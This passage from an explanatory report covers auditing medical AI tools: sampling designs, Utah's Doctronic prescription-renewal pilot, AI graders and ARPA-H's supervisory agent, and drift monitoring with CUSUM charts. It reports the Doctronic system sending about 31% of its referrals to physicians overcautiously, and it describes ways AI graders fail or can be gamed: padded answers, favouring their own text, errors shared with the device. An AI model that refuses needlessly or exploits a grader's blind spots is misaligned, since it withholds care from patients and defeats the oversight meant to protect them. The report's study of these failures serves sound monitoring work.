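Dividing the replies into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratified sampling. In the example above, the equal split is good for studying flagged replies but poor for estimating the overall rate, because one extra error among the unflagged replies would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. For the most precise overall estimate, the auditor should make the number of reviews in each group proportional to

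*N*√(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the group's size and *p* its expected error rate. Suppose a tenth of messages ask about doses and get a serious error 11% of the time, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The overall rate is again 2%. Dose questions should then get about 26% of the reviews, and the audit needs about a quarter fewer reviews than a simple random sample for the same precision. If the guess about which messages are risky turns out to be wrong, the weighted estimate is still right on average, though less precise.

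Stratified sampling is more useful than simple random sampling for rare emergencies. If one message in 500 describes an overdose, a random sample of 1,590 messages will include only about three overdoses. Finding no serious errors in the tool's handling of a separate sample of 300 overdose messages would show that it mishandles fewer than about 1% of such messages. Someone first has to find these messages, and a keyword filter may miss a patient who writes "took the whole packet". Missed messages go into the ordinary group, where they still have a known chance of selection.

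### Stopping early and testing each patient group

An audit can sometimes stop before it reaches its full sample. Dolin and colleagues recommend analyzing the data as it comes in as one way to use fewer expert labels, which are often slow and expensive to obtain. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War.

For the medication tool, reviewers would grade replies in random order and keep a running score. A reply without a serious error adds ln(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01, and a reply with one subtracts ln(0.03/0.02), or about 0.41. The tool passes if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), about 2.77, and the audit ends without a pass if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), about −1.56.

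If reviewers find no serious errors, the tool passes after 271 replies. Each serious error they find adds about 40 replies to that number. On average, the audit takes about 980 reviews if the true rate of serious errors is 2%, and 610 if it is 3%. An audit can by chance run past 1,590 reviews, so auditors usually set a maximum.

These stopping limits account for the repeated looks. An auditor who ran the ordinary 5% test five times as the results came in, and stopped as soon as the tool passed, would have about a 13% chance of passing a tool exactly at the ceiling.

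Separate results for each patient group require many more reviews. To show that the rate is below 3% in each of five age groups, the regulator would need 1,590 reviews per group, or 7,950 in total. Even then, a tool with a true rate of 2% in every group has only a 33% chance of passing all five tests (0.8⁵). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,700 reviews per group, or 13,500 in total. As a compromise, the regulator could keep the 3% ceiling for the overall rate and set a looser one, such as 5%, for each group. That requires about 250 reviews per group, but it would allow a tool to be noticeably worse for some patients.

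### Utah's audit of AI prescription renewals

Utah has set up a staged audit of a generative tool in real use. In January 2026, it launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The system covers 191 common drugs and can't start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

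The parties signed the terms in October 2025, and they appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The audit has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
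| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Reviewers judge whether the renewal was appropriate and how well the AI took the medication history, checked for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and refusals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that disagreements get a further review that rates their risk with an established academic scoring method.

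Reviewing every early case avoids selection bias among those cases, but the first 250 patients may differ from later ones. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a dangerous error would show only that the rate of such errors was below 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds for them. The state has said that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to phase two, which leaves room to decide what qualifies after seeing the results.

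A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size in phase three. At 200 renewals a month, 10% is 20 reviews, and if none contains an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. At 20,000 renewals, 10% is 2,000 reviews, more than the 3% example needs.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results that Utah published in May 2026 for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable" and gives only the 97% figure.

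The 91% is the fairer number, because getting a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also questioned 5% of the renewals that the first accepted, both would have agreed with the AI in only about 86% of cases. The sample is also small. If each of the 250 patients made one request, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around 91% would run from roughly 86% to 95%. The physicians who disagreed had asked for more information, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewals were dangerous.

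The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers agreed with this in 69% of them and thought it overcautious in 31%, so about 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help patients, but the phase one results would then apply to an earlier version of the system.

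About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. The disagreements it had seen carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

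The physicians who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every decision. With one renewal per patient, a 10% check would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. If reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

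In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of any sampling audit, and whether it is acceptable depends on how many errors could occur between reviews and how serious they would be.

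Utah has nevertheless expanded the approach. A second pilot, for psychiatric medicines, also begins with an audit of the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). This time the state is bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

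### What radiologists learned from checking each other

Radiologists have audited each other's work for decades. A radiologist reading a new scan often compares it with the patient's previous one. In RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology started in 2002, the radiologist also scores the colleague's report on that previous scan, which takes little extra time. In early results, reviewers disagreed with their colleagues in only about 3% of cases.

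Radiologists disagree much more often when the review is blind. Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, asked three experienced radiologists to reread 60 scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases, and with their own in 32%. Most of the patients had cancer, and some disagreements were about what to recommend next, so these are not simply rates of missed disease. Still, the large gap between blind and non-blind review suggests that radiologists who see a colleague's report first are strongly anchored by it, which was also a concern in the NHS medication study.

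RADPEER's selection method also makes error rates hard to estimate. Patients who never have a second scan can't enter the sample, and busy radiologists may choose easy cases to score. Many departments have since moved from scoring to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive mistakes for colleagues to discuss. Peer learning is probably a better way to improve, but it can't produce an error rate, for the same reason that complaints can't.

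### Audits in clinics and hospitals

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a Nairobi trial in which OpenAI and a network of 15 clinics gave some clinicians an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians then audited a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors in the clinicians' decisions. This design measures the care patients received, including cases in which the clinician ignored a good warning or followed a bad one. It needs a comparison group to estimate how many of the errors clinicians would have made without the assistant.

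ChatEHR lets staff at Stanford's hospital system question a patient's record in ordinary language. In 2026, the hospital system estimated that the tool's outputs contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Summaries were the most common use. A regulator couldn't compare these averages with a 3% ceiling, because an average of 0.73 could mean one small error in most summaries or several dangerous errors in a few. The audit would also have to report the share of summaries with at least one serious error.

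Routine audits still seem uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe the usual performance checks as manual and sporadic, and add that clinicians may notice a decline only after it has done significant harm.

### Do clinicians have the time?

Grading replies for one national audit of the medication tool would add only modestly to clinicians' workload. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 1,590 replies, they need 265 hours between them, plus some time to settle disagreements. At $150 an hour, that is about $40,000 a quarter. The tool's maker could presumably afford this, since the tool sends three million replies in that time.

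As with local retests, the objection is stronger if every hospital has to run its own audit. A thousand hospitals could instead contribute to one pooled sample, but each would supply only one or two replies, so the audit would miss a fault that affected a single hospital. A regulator could combine a pooled audit with larger samples from a few hospitals, chosen at random and changed each year.

Lack of time limits audits most when errors are very rare, because nobody will pay clinicians to read 30,000 replies every quarter. AI graders could screen far more replies and send the suspicious ones to clinicians. Clinicians would still have to check a random sample of the replies that the graders passed to find out what the graders miss.

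### When a reply looks right but the patient is harmed

Reviewers can judge a reply only by the information in front of them. If a patient asks the medication tool about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee and doesn't mention having kidney disease, the reply may look sensible to every reviewer and still harm the patient. A board member made a similar point in minutes published by the State of Utah, saying that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives and that patients sometimes leave things out.

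Access to health records would help with this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to the patient's existing record. Even if the tool doesn't have the record, an auditor could obtain it for a sample of patients.

Suppose reviewers of the medication tool, reading only the text, find serious errors in 2% of replies. They then pick 200 of the apparently sound replies at random, check the patients' full records and telephone the patients to ask what they did. If two of the 200 replies were dangerous, the estimated total error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. This estimate is imprecise, because two in 200 is compatible with a rate of 0.1% to 3.6% among the apparently sound replies, but it would show that the text review had missed enough errors to matter.

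This kind of follow-up is harder if the tool works outside the patient's usual care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert a patient's own doctor to a renewal, although it sends the data to a network that many electronic record systems can access. A doctor who sees the patient for dizziness three weeks later may not know that an AI renewed the blood pressure tablets. To find such cases, the auditor would need permission to contact patients or link their records, and would have to arrange this before the tool went into use.

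## Using AI models to grade the outputs

The medication tool sends three million replies in a quarter. If clinicians spent five minutes reading each one, they would need 250,000 hours, or more than 500 people reading full time for the whole quarter. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs, could finish in days. Clinicians' time is also scarce. Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford radiology professor, says that demand for healthcare exceeds physicians' capacity (Vuong, 2026, *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*).

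An audit of 1,590 replies can already check the overall error rate, so the volume of replies is less of a reason to use graders for that purpose. Graders are more useful for finding very rare errors. Suppose one reply in 10,000, or 300 a quarter, contains an error that could kill someone. A grader that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other replies would send clinicians about 15,300 replies, including 270 dangerous ones. That is one in 57, compared with one in 10,000 in a random sample.

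### What the FDA has said about AI graders

The FDA was considering using AI models to grade outputs before its August 2026 discussion paper. Slides from the FDA's engineering laboratories list benchmarks, expert review and "model-based evaluation", including automated testing, as ways to assess generative AI.

Innolitics, a consultancy, says the FDA's expectation that graders be independent of the device maker and the foundation model's developer "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics infers that a language model may serve as the adjudicator if it is independent and qualified, and thinks the maker should also validate it against a subsample graded by humans. Innolitics sells this kind of work, and the FDA's discussion paper does not commit the agency to anything, so it is too early to treat AI grades as accepted evidence.

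Independence is also harder to define for a model than for a doctor. If the medication tool runs on one company's model, a grader from the same company is clearly not independent. A competitor's model would formally qualify, but somebody still has to write its prompt and choose its settings. If the device maker does that, it can make the grader more lenient without changing the model itself.

The FDA separately asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a device is sold. Unlike an adjudicator, which scores a set of outputs for a test, a supervisory agent monitors a device in use and may be able to stop it. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks how to evaluate the supervisory agent itself.

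### From a rubric to a corrected error rate

An AI grader needs a rubric, as a human auditor does, but its instructions must be more explicit. "Does the reply give a dose above the maximum for this patient's age and kidney function?" is a better question than "Is this reply safe?", which is too vague. The grader should see the same patient details that a clinician would, and should quote the passage that led it to flag a reply so that an expert can check the reason quickly.

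The developers then adjust the grader's prompt on one set of expert-graded replies and validate it on another. A random validation set contains too few errors to estimate precisely what share the grader catches. At an error rate of 2.4%, 500 replies include about 12 errors, and if the grader catches 11 of them, the 95% interval for that share runs from 62% to nearly 100%. If the developers add known errors to the set and the grader catches 184 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 87% to 95%.

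After validation, the grader scores every output, and experts recheck a random subsample without seeing its grades. Their disagreements with the grader show how far its total is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the general method in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). Let *g* be 1 if the grader flags an output and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if the experts find a serious error and 0 if they don't. With *N* outputs in total and *n* rechecked,

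corrected rate = (1/*N*) Σ *g* − (1/*n*) Σ (*g* − *y*)

where the first sum runs over all the outputs and the second over the rechecked ones. The first term is the grader's own estimate, and the second is its average error. The 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(Var(*g*)/*N* + Var(*g* − *y*)/*n*)

Suppose the grader flags 2.8% of 10,000 replies. Experts recheck 500 and find that it wrongly flagged three and missed one. Its average error is (3 − 1)/500 = 0.4%, so the corrected rate is 2.8% − 0.4% = 2.4%. For the margin, Var(*g*) is 0.028 × 0.972 ≈ 0.027, and Var(*g* − *y*) is about 4/500 = 0.008. The margin is then

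1.96 × √(0.027/10,000 + 0.008/500) ≈ 0.85 percentage points

The 500 expert reviews alone would also give an estimate of 2.4%, but with a margin of error of 1.3 points. Adding the AI grader's results makes the estimate about as precise as one from 1,250 expert reviews alone.

The result still doesn't prove that the tool is under its 3% ceiling, because 2.4% plus 0.85 points is more than 3%. If the estimate stayed at 2.4%, experts would have to recheck about 750 replies to bring the upper limit (95%, one-sided) below 3%, compared with about 1,760 without the grader. The formula is also an approximation that works best with many disagreements, and there were only four. One more missed error among the 500 would have raised the estimate by 0.2 points.

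### When a grader doesn't help

A less accurate grader can leave the regulator no better off. Suppose another grader flags 4.0% of the same replies, and the experts find that it wrongly flagged ten of the 500 and missed two:

| | Better grader | Weaker grader | Experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 2.8% | 4.0% | – |
| Wrongly flagged, of 500 | 3 | 10 | – |
| Missed, of 500 | 1 | 2 | – |
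| Estimated error rate | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 95% margin | 0.85 points | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

The correction removes the weaker grader's bias. Without it, the grader's raw figure of 4.0% would look like a breach of the ceiling. But the corrected interval is no narrower than the one from the experts' reviews alone, so grading the other 9,500 replies did not make the estimate more precise.

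A grader helps only if it disagrees with experts less often than the device errs. A grader that passed every reply would be useless, but it would disagree with the experts only when the device made an error, which is 2.4% of the time. The weaker grader also disagrees with them on 2.4% of replies (12 in 500), so it is about as useful as passing everything. The better grader disagrees on 0.8%, which is below the device's error rate.

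*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) makes this rule less strict by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight that shrinks as the grader gets worse. With the best weight, a little under a half, the weaker grader would cut the margin to about 1.1 points. But *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

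The fewer errors a device makes, the more accurate its grader has to be. For a tool that makes a serious error in one reply out of 1,000, the grader would have to disagree with experts less than once in 1,000 replies. Developers often propose much looser standards. In a 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics described a process in which engineers and radiologists would audit an AI grader against acceptance rates above 95%, and a second model would check the first. A grader that just met that standard could disagree with the experts on nearly 5% of outputs. It might still be useful for a device that errs in 20% of cases, but not for one that errs in 2%.

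### How closely graders match clinicians

Published comparisons show that AI graders agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In *Automating evaluation of AI text generation in healthcare* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues had several models grade summaries of patients' records. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with human graders (1 is perfect agreement) and took 22 seconds per evaluation.

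Agreement was much lower in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), by Bedi, Cui and colleagues, which covers a wide range of medical tasks. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the ratings of a jury of several models and those of clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The jury was therefore a reasonable substitute for one more clinician, but neither would be precise enough to detect a one-point change in a rare error.

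Checking facts seems easier than judging quality. *VeriFact* (2025) splits a hospital summary into short statements and checks each against the patient's record. It matched the clinicians' final verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' grades better than the average physician did in five of seven themes.

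These studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current graders may do better. Their results are hard to apply to the medication tool because they cover general quality or single statements, not rare and serious errors. Percentage agreement is particularly misleading for rare errors. A grader that passed every reply would catch no errors, yet it would agree with experts on 97.6% of the tool's replies, a higher score than VeriFact's.

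Disagreement among experts also limits what a validation study can show. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more in a rating task. If a single physician sets the reference standard, some of the grader's apparent mistakes will be the physician's. A panel that discusses each disagreement gives a fairer test, though it takes more time per reply. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also warn that noise in human labels can carry over into the grader. For example, a grader tuned to one lenient physician's verdicts would be lenient on all three million replies.

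### Errors that the grader and the device share

A grader is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the device. Suppose the medication tool gives a dose from an old guideline, and the grader learned the same guideline from similar training data. The grader will pass the reply with confidence. If the tool makes 240 serious errors in 10,000 replies, and the grader misses half of them and wrongly flags 20 sound replies, the measured error rate will be 1.4% when the true rate is 2.4%.

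Random rechecks correct this on average. In a sample of 500, experts should find about six missed errors and one false flag, which brings the estimate back to 2.4%. A maker that skipped the rechecks, or sent experts only the flagged replies, would not discover the missed errors.

Using a grader from another company is only a partial solution, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different developers. Regulators would naturally choose the most accurate models as graders, but those graders would be more likely to share the errors of an accurate model they were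 grading.

Graders can also favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. A tool could therefore seem to improve after a change of foundation model when it had not. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.6% of sound replies and catches 90% of serious errors in another model's text, but only 75% in text from its own family. If the medication tool moved to a model from that family and its true error rate stayed at 2.4%, the share of flagged replies would fall from 2.7% to 2.4%. Experts would have to check a fresh sample after every change of model, because a correction based on the old replies would no longer apply.

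Length can mislead a grader too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded answers with reworded copies of points already in them. Two of the three models they tested rated the padded answer as better about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Current models are probably less susceptible, but a device maker that can query the grader freely has a strong incentive to learn which features raise its scores. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the grader's prompt secret and having an outside organisation run it.

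### When the grader itself changes

Most graders run on rented models, so a supplier can replace the model behind the grader just as it can replace the one behind the device. If an update turned the better grader in the example into the weaker one, the share of flagged replies would rise from 2.8% to 4.0%. The medication tool would suddenly appear much worse, although its true error rate hadn't changed. An update in the other direction could hide a real decline in the tool's performance.

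The simplest protection against changes in the grader is to run a downloadable model on the regulator's or auditor's own machines and not update it. If the grader has to be a model hosted by a vendor, the auditor can keep a fixed set of old replies graded by experts and rerun the grader on them before each audit. If its grades for those replies have changed, the grader is at least part of the reason for any new trend. But this check doesn't show how well the grader handles new medicines or a new style of reply, so it can't replace the random rechecks.

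Even if the grading model is never updated, it needs a new rubric when guidelines change, and the new grades then can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To measure the effect of the change, the auditor can grade some of the same replies under both rubrics and report the difference.

### The FDA's radiology contract

The FDA is paying for a large test of AI graders. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month research contract that took effect on 22 June 2026. Cognita is to build a jury of several language models that grade radiology reports written by humans or AI, and apply it to about a million patient exams. Chaudhari, who co-founded the company, leads the project.

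The dataset's main attraction is its size. Traditional studies, in which radiologists read each exam, cover only a few hundred. If a condition appears in one exam in 10,000, a study of 300 exams will probably include no cases, while a million exams should include about 100. Cognita also plans to compare results across patient groups, care settings and scanner makers.

A jury should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. If three models each miss 10% of errors independently, a majority vote will miss only 2.8%. If they all miss the same errors, the jury will still miss 10%. The findings on correlated errors suggest that a real jury's miss rate would fall between these two figures, and measuring it would be one of the most useful things the project could do.

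The jury builds on GREEN, an open-source method from the same researchers that looks for clinically important differences between a radiologist's report and an AI's. Comparing two reports shows where they disagree, but not necessarily which is right. If the AI mentions a small nodule that the radiologist overlooked, GREEN may count the nodule as an AI error. The project therefore sends large discrepancies to radiologists, who decide whether the cause was an error by the AI that drafted the report, a split jury or an ambiguous case. As with any grader, radiologists also need to read a random sample of the reports that caused no disagreement.

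Cognita is not a neutral party, because it develops AI that drafts radiology reports and belongs to a group of companies around Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. That experience is useful for building a grader, but by the FDA's own standard of independence, someone else should use the jury to judge Cognita's products. The project had no published results as of Pennic's September 2026 article, and the contract runs until December 2027.

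### Agents that supervise other agents

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, wants to do more than grade outputs afterwards. Its ADVOCATE programme is paying for AI agents that would manage heart failure patients between visits, and for a supervisory agent to monitor them. *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the funding could create a route to regulatory approval for later clinical AI. Haider Warraich, who runs the programme, expects the supervisory agent to be the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

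ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the supervisory agent to read both the patient's messages and the heart agent's outputs, and to assess their accuracy, their risk and how urgent the patient's condition is. The supervisor then decides whether an action can go ahead or should go to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The supervisor must also keep audit logs and send anonymised data to regulators.

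Stopping errors before they reach patients could do far more good than counting them. Suppose the heart agent makes 240 serious errors in 10,000 actions, and the supervisor catches 80% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the sound actions. Clinicians would have to review 387 actions, and only 48 errors would get through, cutting the rate of serious errors that reach patients from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But about half of the stopped actions would be sound, and clinicians who see that many false alarms may start approving everything.

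ARPA-H chose a Stanford team to build the supervisor. Its design has three stages, each more expensive to run than the last: a filter for unusual cases, a set of rules, and an auditing agent that researches each claim and gives reasons a human can inspect. The early stages cost little, so the supervisor can check every action. But if each stage passes on only the actions it flags as suspicious, an error missed at any stage goes undetected. If each stage catches 90% of the errors that reach it, the three together catch only 73%. The filter may miss a dose that is slightly too high for one patient, for example, because the dose isn't unusual enough.

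ARPA-H calls the supervisor independent, but it requires the teams building the two kinds of agent to share data and resources and to integrate their work into "one, multi-agent product". Shared data could give both agents the same blind spots. As a safeguard, ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the programme from outside. It also strongly prefers the supervisor to be open source, which would let other researchers look for its weaknesses.

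The plan is for the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status that lets device makers use a tool for a specified purpose without justifying it again each time. This is hard to reconcile with two of ARPA-H's other requirements. The supervisor must work for any disease, but good results with heart failure are weak evidence of how well it would notice an error in cancer treatment. It must also support continuous learning, so the version in use a year later might not be the one the FDA qualified. The supervisor would then need its own change control plan and expert rechecks.

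None of this has been tested on patients yet. ARPA-H had planned to choose its teams by June 2026, but the awards didn't become public until September. The schedule allows six months for early prototypes and nine months before a formal evaluation with simulated patients, so neither was due by December 2026. The large studies in health systems, which would test the supervisor as a monitoring tool after deployment, come after the first two years.

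## Statistical monitoring for drift

Audits and repeat exams measure a tool at intervals, so a fault that begins the day after one can continue undetected until the next. Drift monitoring can catch such faults sooner by automatically tracking data from the tool in daily use and raising an alarm when the figures move further than chance would explain. The FDA's discussion paper lists this as one of its three options for supervising devices after sale. The agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes its engineers' projects on unusual inputs, drift in data and performance, and ways to evaluate a model across several hospitals.

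### What to watch

A monitor for the medication tool could follow four kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example | Cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, the drugs they ask about | Little | Whether the replies are right |
| Outputs | Length of replies, share that send the patient to a doctor | Little | Whether a change is for better or worse |
| Graded performance | Share of replies with a serious error | Expert time | Errors that aren't visible in the text |
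| Outcomes | Hospital stays among users | A long wait, access to records | Whether the tool caused them |

Inputs can change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay. But the model's average AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient with a condition above one without it, barely changed. Staff who responded to an alarm on the inputs would have found little change in AUROC, but the alarm would still have been worth checking, because AUROC covered only the 14 conditions the model already knew and couldn't reveal a failure to recognise a new disease.

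Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example after a guideline or foundation model changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation was probably random, but monitoring the inputs would not have detected any of it, because the questions were identical.

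Even graded performance can look stable if the measure is too coarse. Guan and colleagues also describe models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models' AUROC, which measures how well they rank patients by risk, stayed about the same, but the risks they predicted drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that treats everyone above a 20% predicted risk would then treat the wrong patients. In the Ontario study, too, scores for single diseases changed more than the averages.

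### Comparing time windows

The simplest method compares a recent window of data with a reference period. In the notation of Dolin and colleagues, with *p*₀ for the distribution of the data in the reference period and *p*₁ for the distribution now, the test is

H₀: *p*₀ = *p*₁

H₁: *p*₀ ≠ *p*₁

For a single number, such as a patient's age, standard statistical tests are enough. For images or text, software turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. It then measures the distance between the two sets of embeddings, often with the same MMD formula that testers use to detect when the model behind an interface has changed.

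These comparisons need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients. With 500 images per window, the test never came close to detecting the change. With 4,000, it detected the change once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. The sensitivity also varied in ways the team couldn't explain. An increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took an increase of 30% for patients over 65. The absence of an alarm is therefore better evidence of stability for some groups than for others.

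A window can also dilute a change that begins partway through it. Suppose experts grade 400 of the medication tool's replies each month, and the alarm sounds at 14 serious errors. If the serious error rate doubles from 2% to 4% on the first of the month, the alarm has a 73% chance of sounding that month. If the rate doubles halfway through the month, it averages 3% for the month, and the chance falls to 32%.

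### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor tests the same question again and again, so its false alarms accumulate. With twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Watching several signals at once causes more false alarms, and pooling the data from month to month doesn't solve the problem. An analyst who keeps testing the pooled data at the 5% level indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm.

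Making each test stricter would correct this. If each of the twelve monthly tests has about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the yearly risk stays near 5%, but triggering the alarm then takes 17 errors in a month instead of 14. This lowers the chance of detecting a doubled error rate within a month from 73% to 43%.

Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s by using control charts. A basic chart plots one figure a day, such as the average length of the tool's replies, between two limits, usually set three standard deviations above and below the normal average (μ ± 3σ). If the daily figures follow a normal distribution, a stable process crosses a limit by chance about once in 370 days. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the limits separate ordinary variation, which needs no response, from variation with a special cause, which the hospital should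 investigate. Because the basic chart compares each day's figure with the limits separately, a small, lasting drop in performance can stay inside them for months.

### A cumulative sum chart for the medication tool

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small and lasting changes because it carries evidence over from one case to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Suppose the medication tool's normal rate of serious errors is 2%, and the regulator wants to know quickly if it rises to 4%. After each graded reply, the monitor updates a running total *S*:

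*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + *w*)

*w* = ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.693 if the reply contains a serious error

*w* = ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.0206 if it doesn't

Each step compares how likely the result is under the two error rates. An error adds a lot to the running total because it is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, while a correct reply subtracts very little because it is almost equally likely at both. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4, for which six errors in a row would be enough.

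At an error rate of 2%, the total changes on average by 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 ≈ −0.006 per reply, so it keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it rises on average by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079 per reply, so it takes roughly 4/0.0079 ≈ 500 graded replies after the change to reach 4 and trigger detection. The exact average is about 410, because the total can't fall below zero during a run of correct replies. In an unlucky run, detection can take more than 1,000 replies.

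The time this takes depends on how fast a hospital grades replies:

| | Busy hospital | Quiet hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Replies graded per week | 250 | 20 |
| Time to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | 2 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Average time between false alarms | about 9 months | nearly 10 years |

If both hospitals grade one reply in ten, the harm before detection is the same, even though the quieter hospital takes 25 weeks to detect the drift. Each would send about 5,000 replies before detection, including 100 more serious errors than usual. Quiet hospitals could shorten the wait by pooling their graded replies, but, as with a pooled audit, this would only help with faults they share.

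The alarm level balances false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. At a level of 4, a sound tool causes a false alarm about once in 10,000 graded replies. Raising the level to 5 would make false alarms nearly three times rarer but add about 125 replies to the average delay. The chart is also much slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was built for. A rise from 2% to 3%, the regulator's ceiling, would take about 1,100 replies to detect on average. The absence of an alarm therefore can't replace an audit that demonstrates the rate is below 3%.

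### Tests that stay valid however often anyone looks

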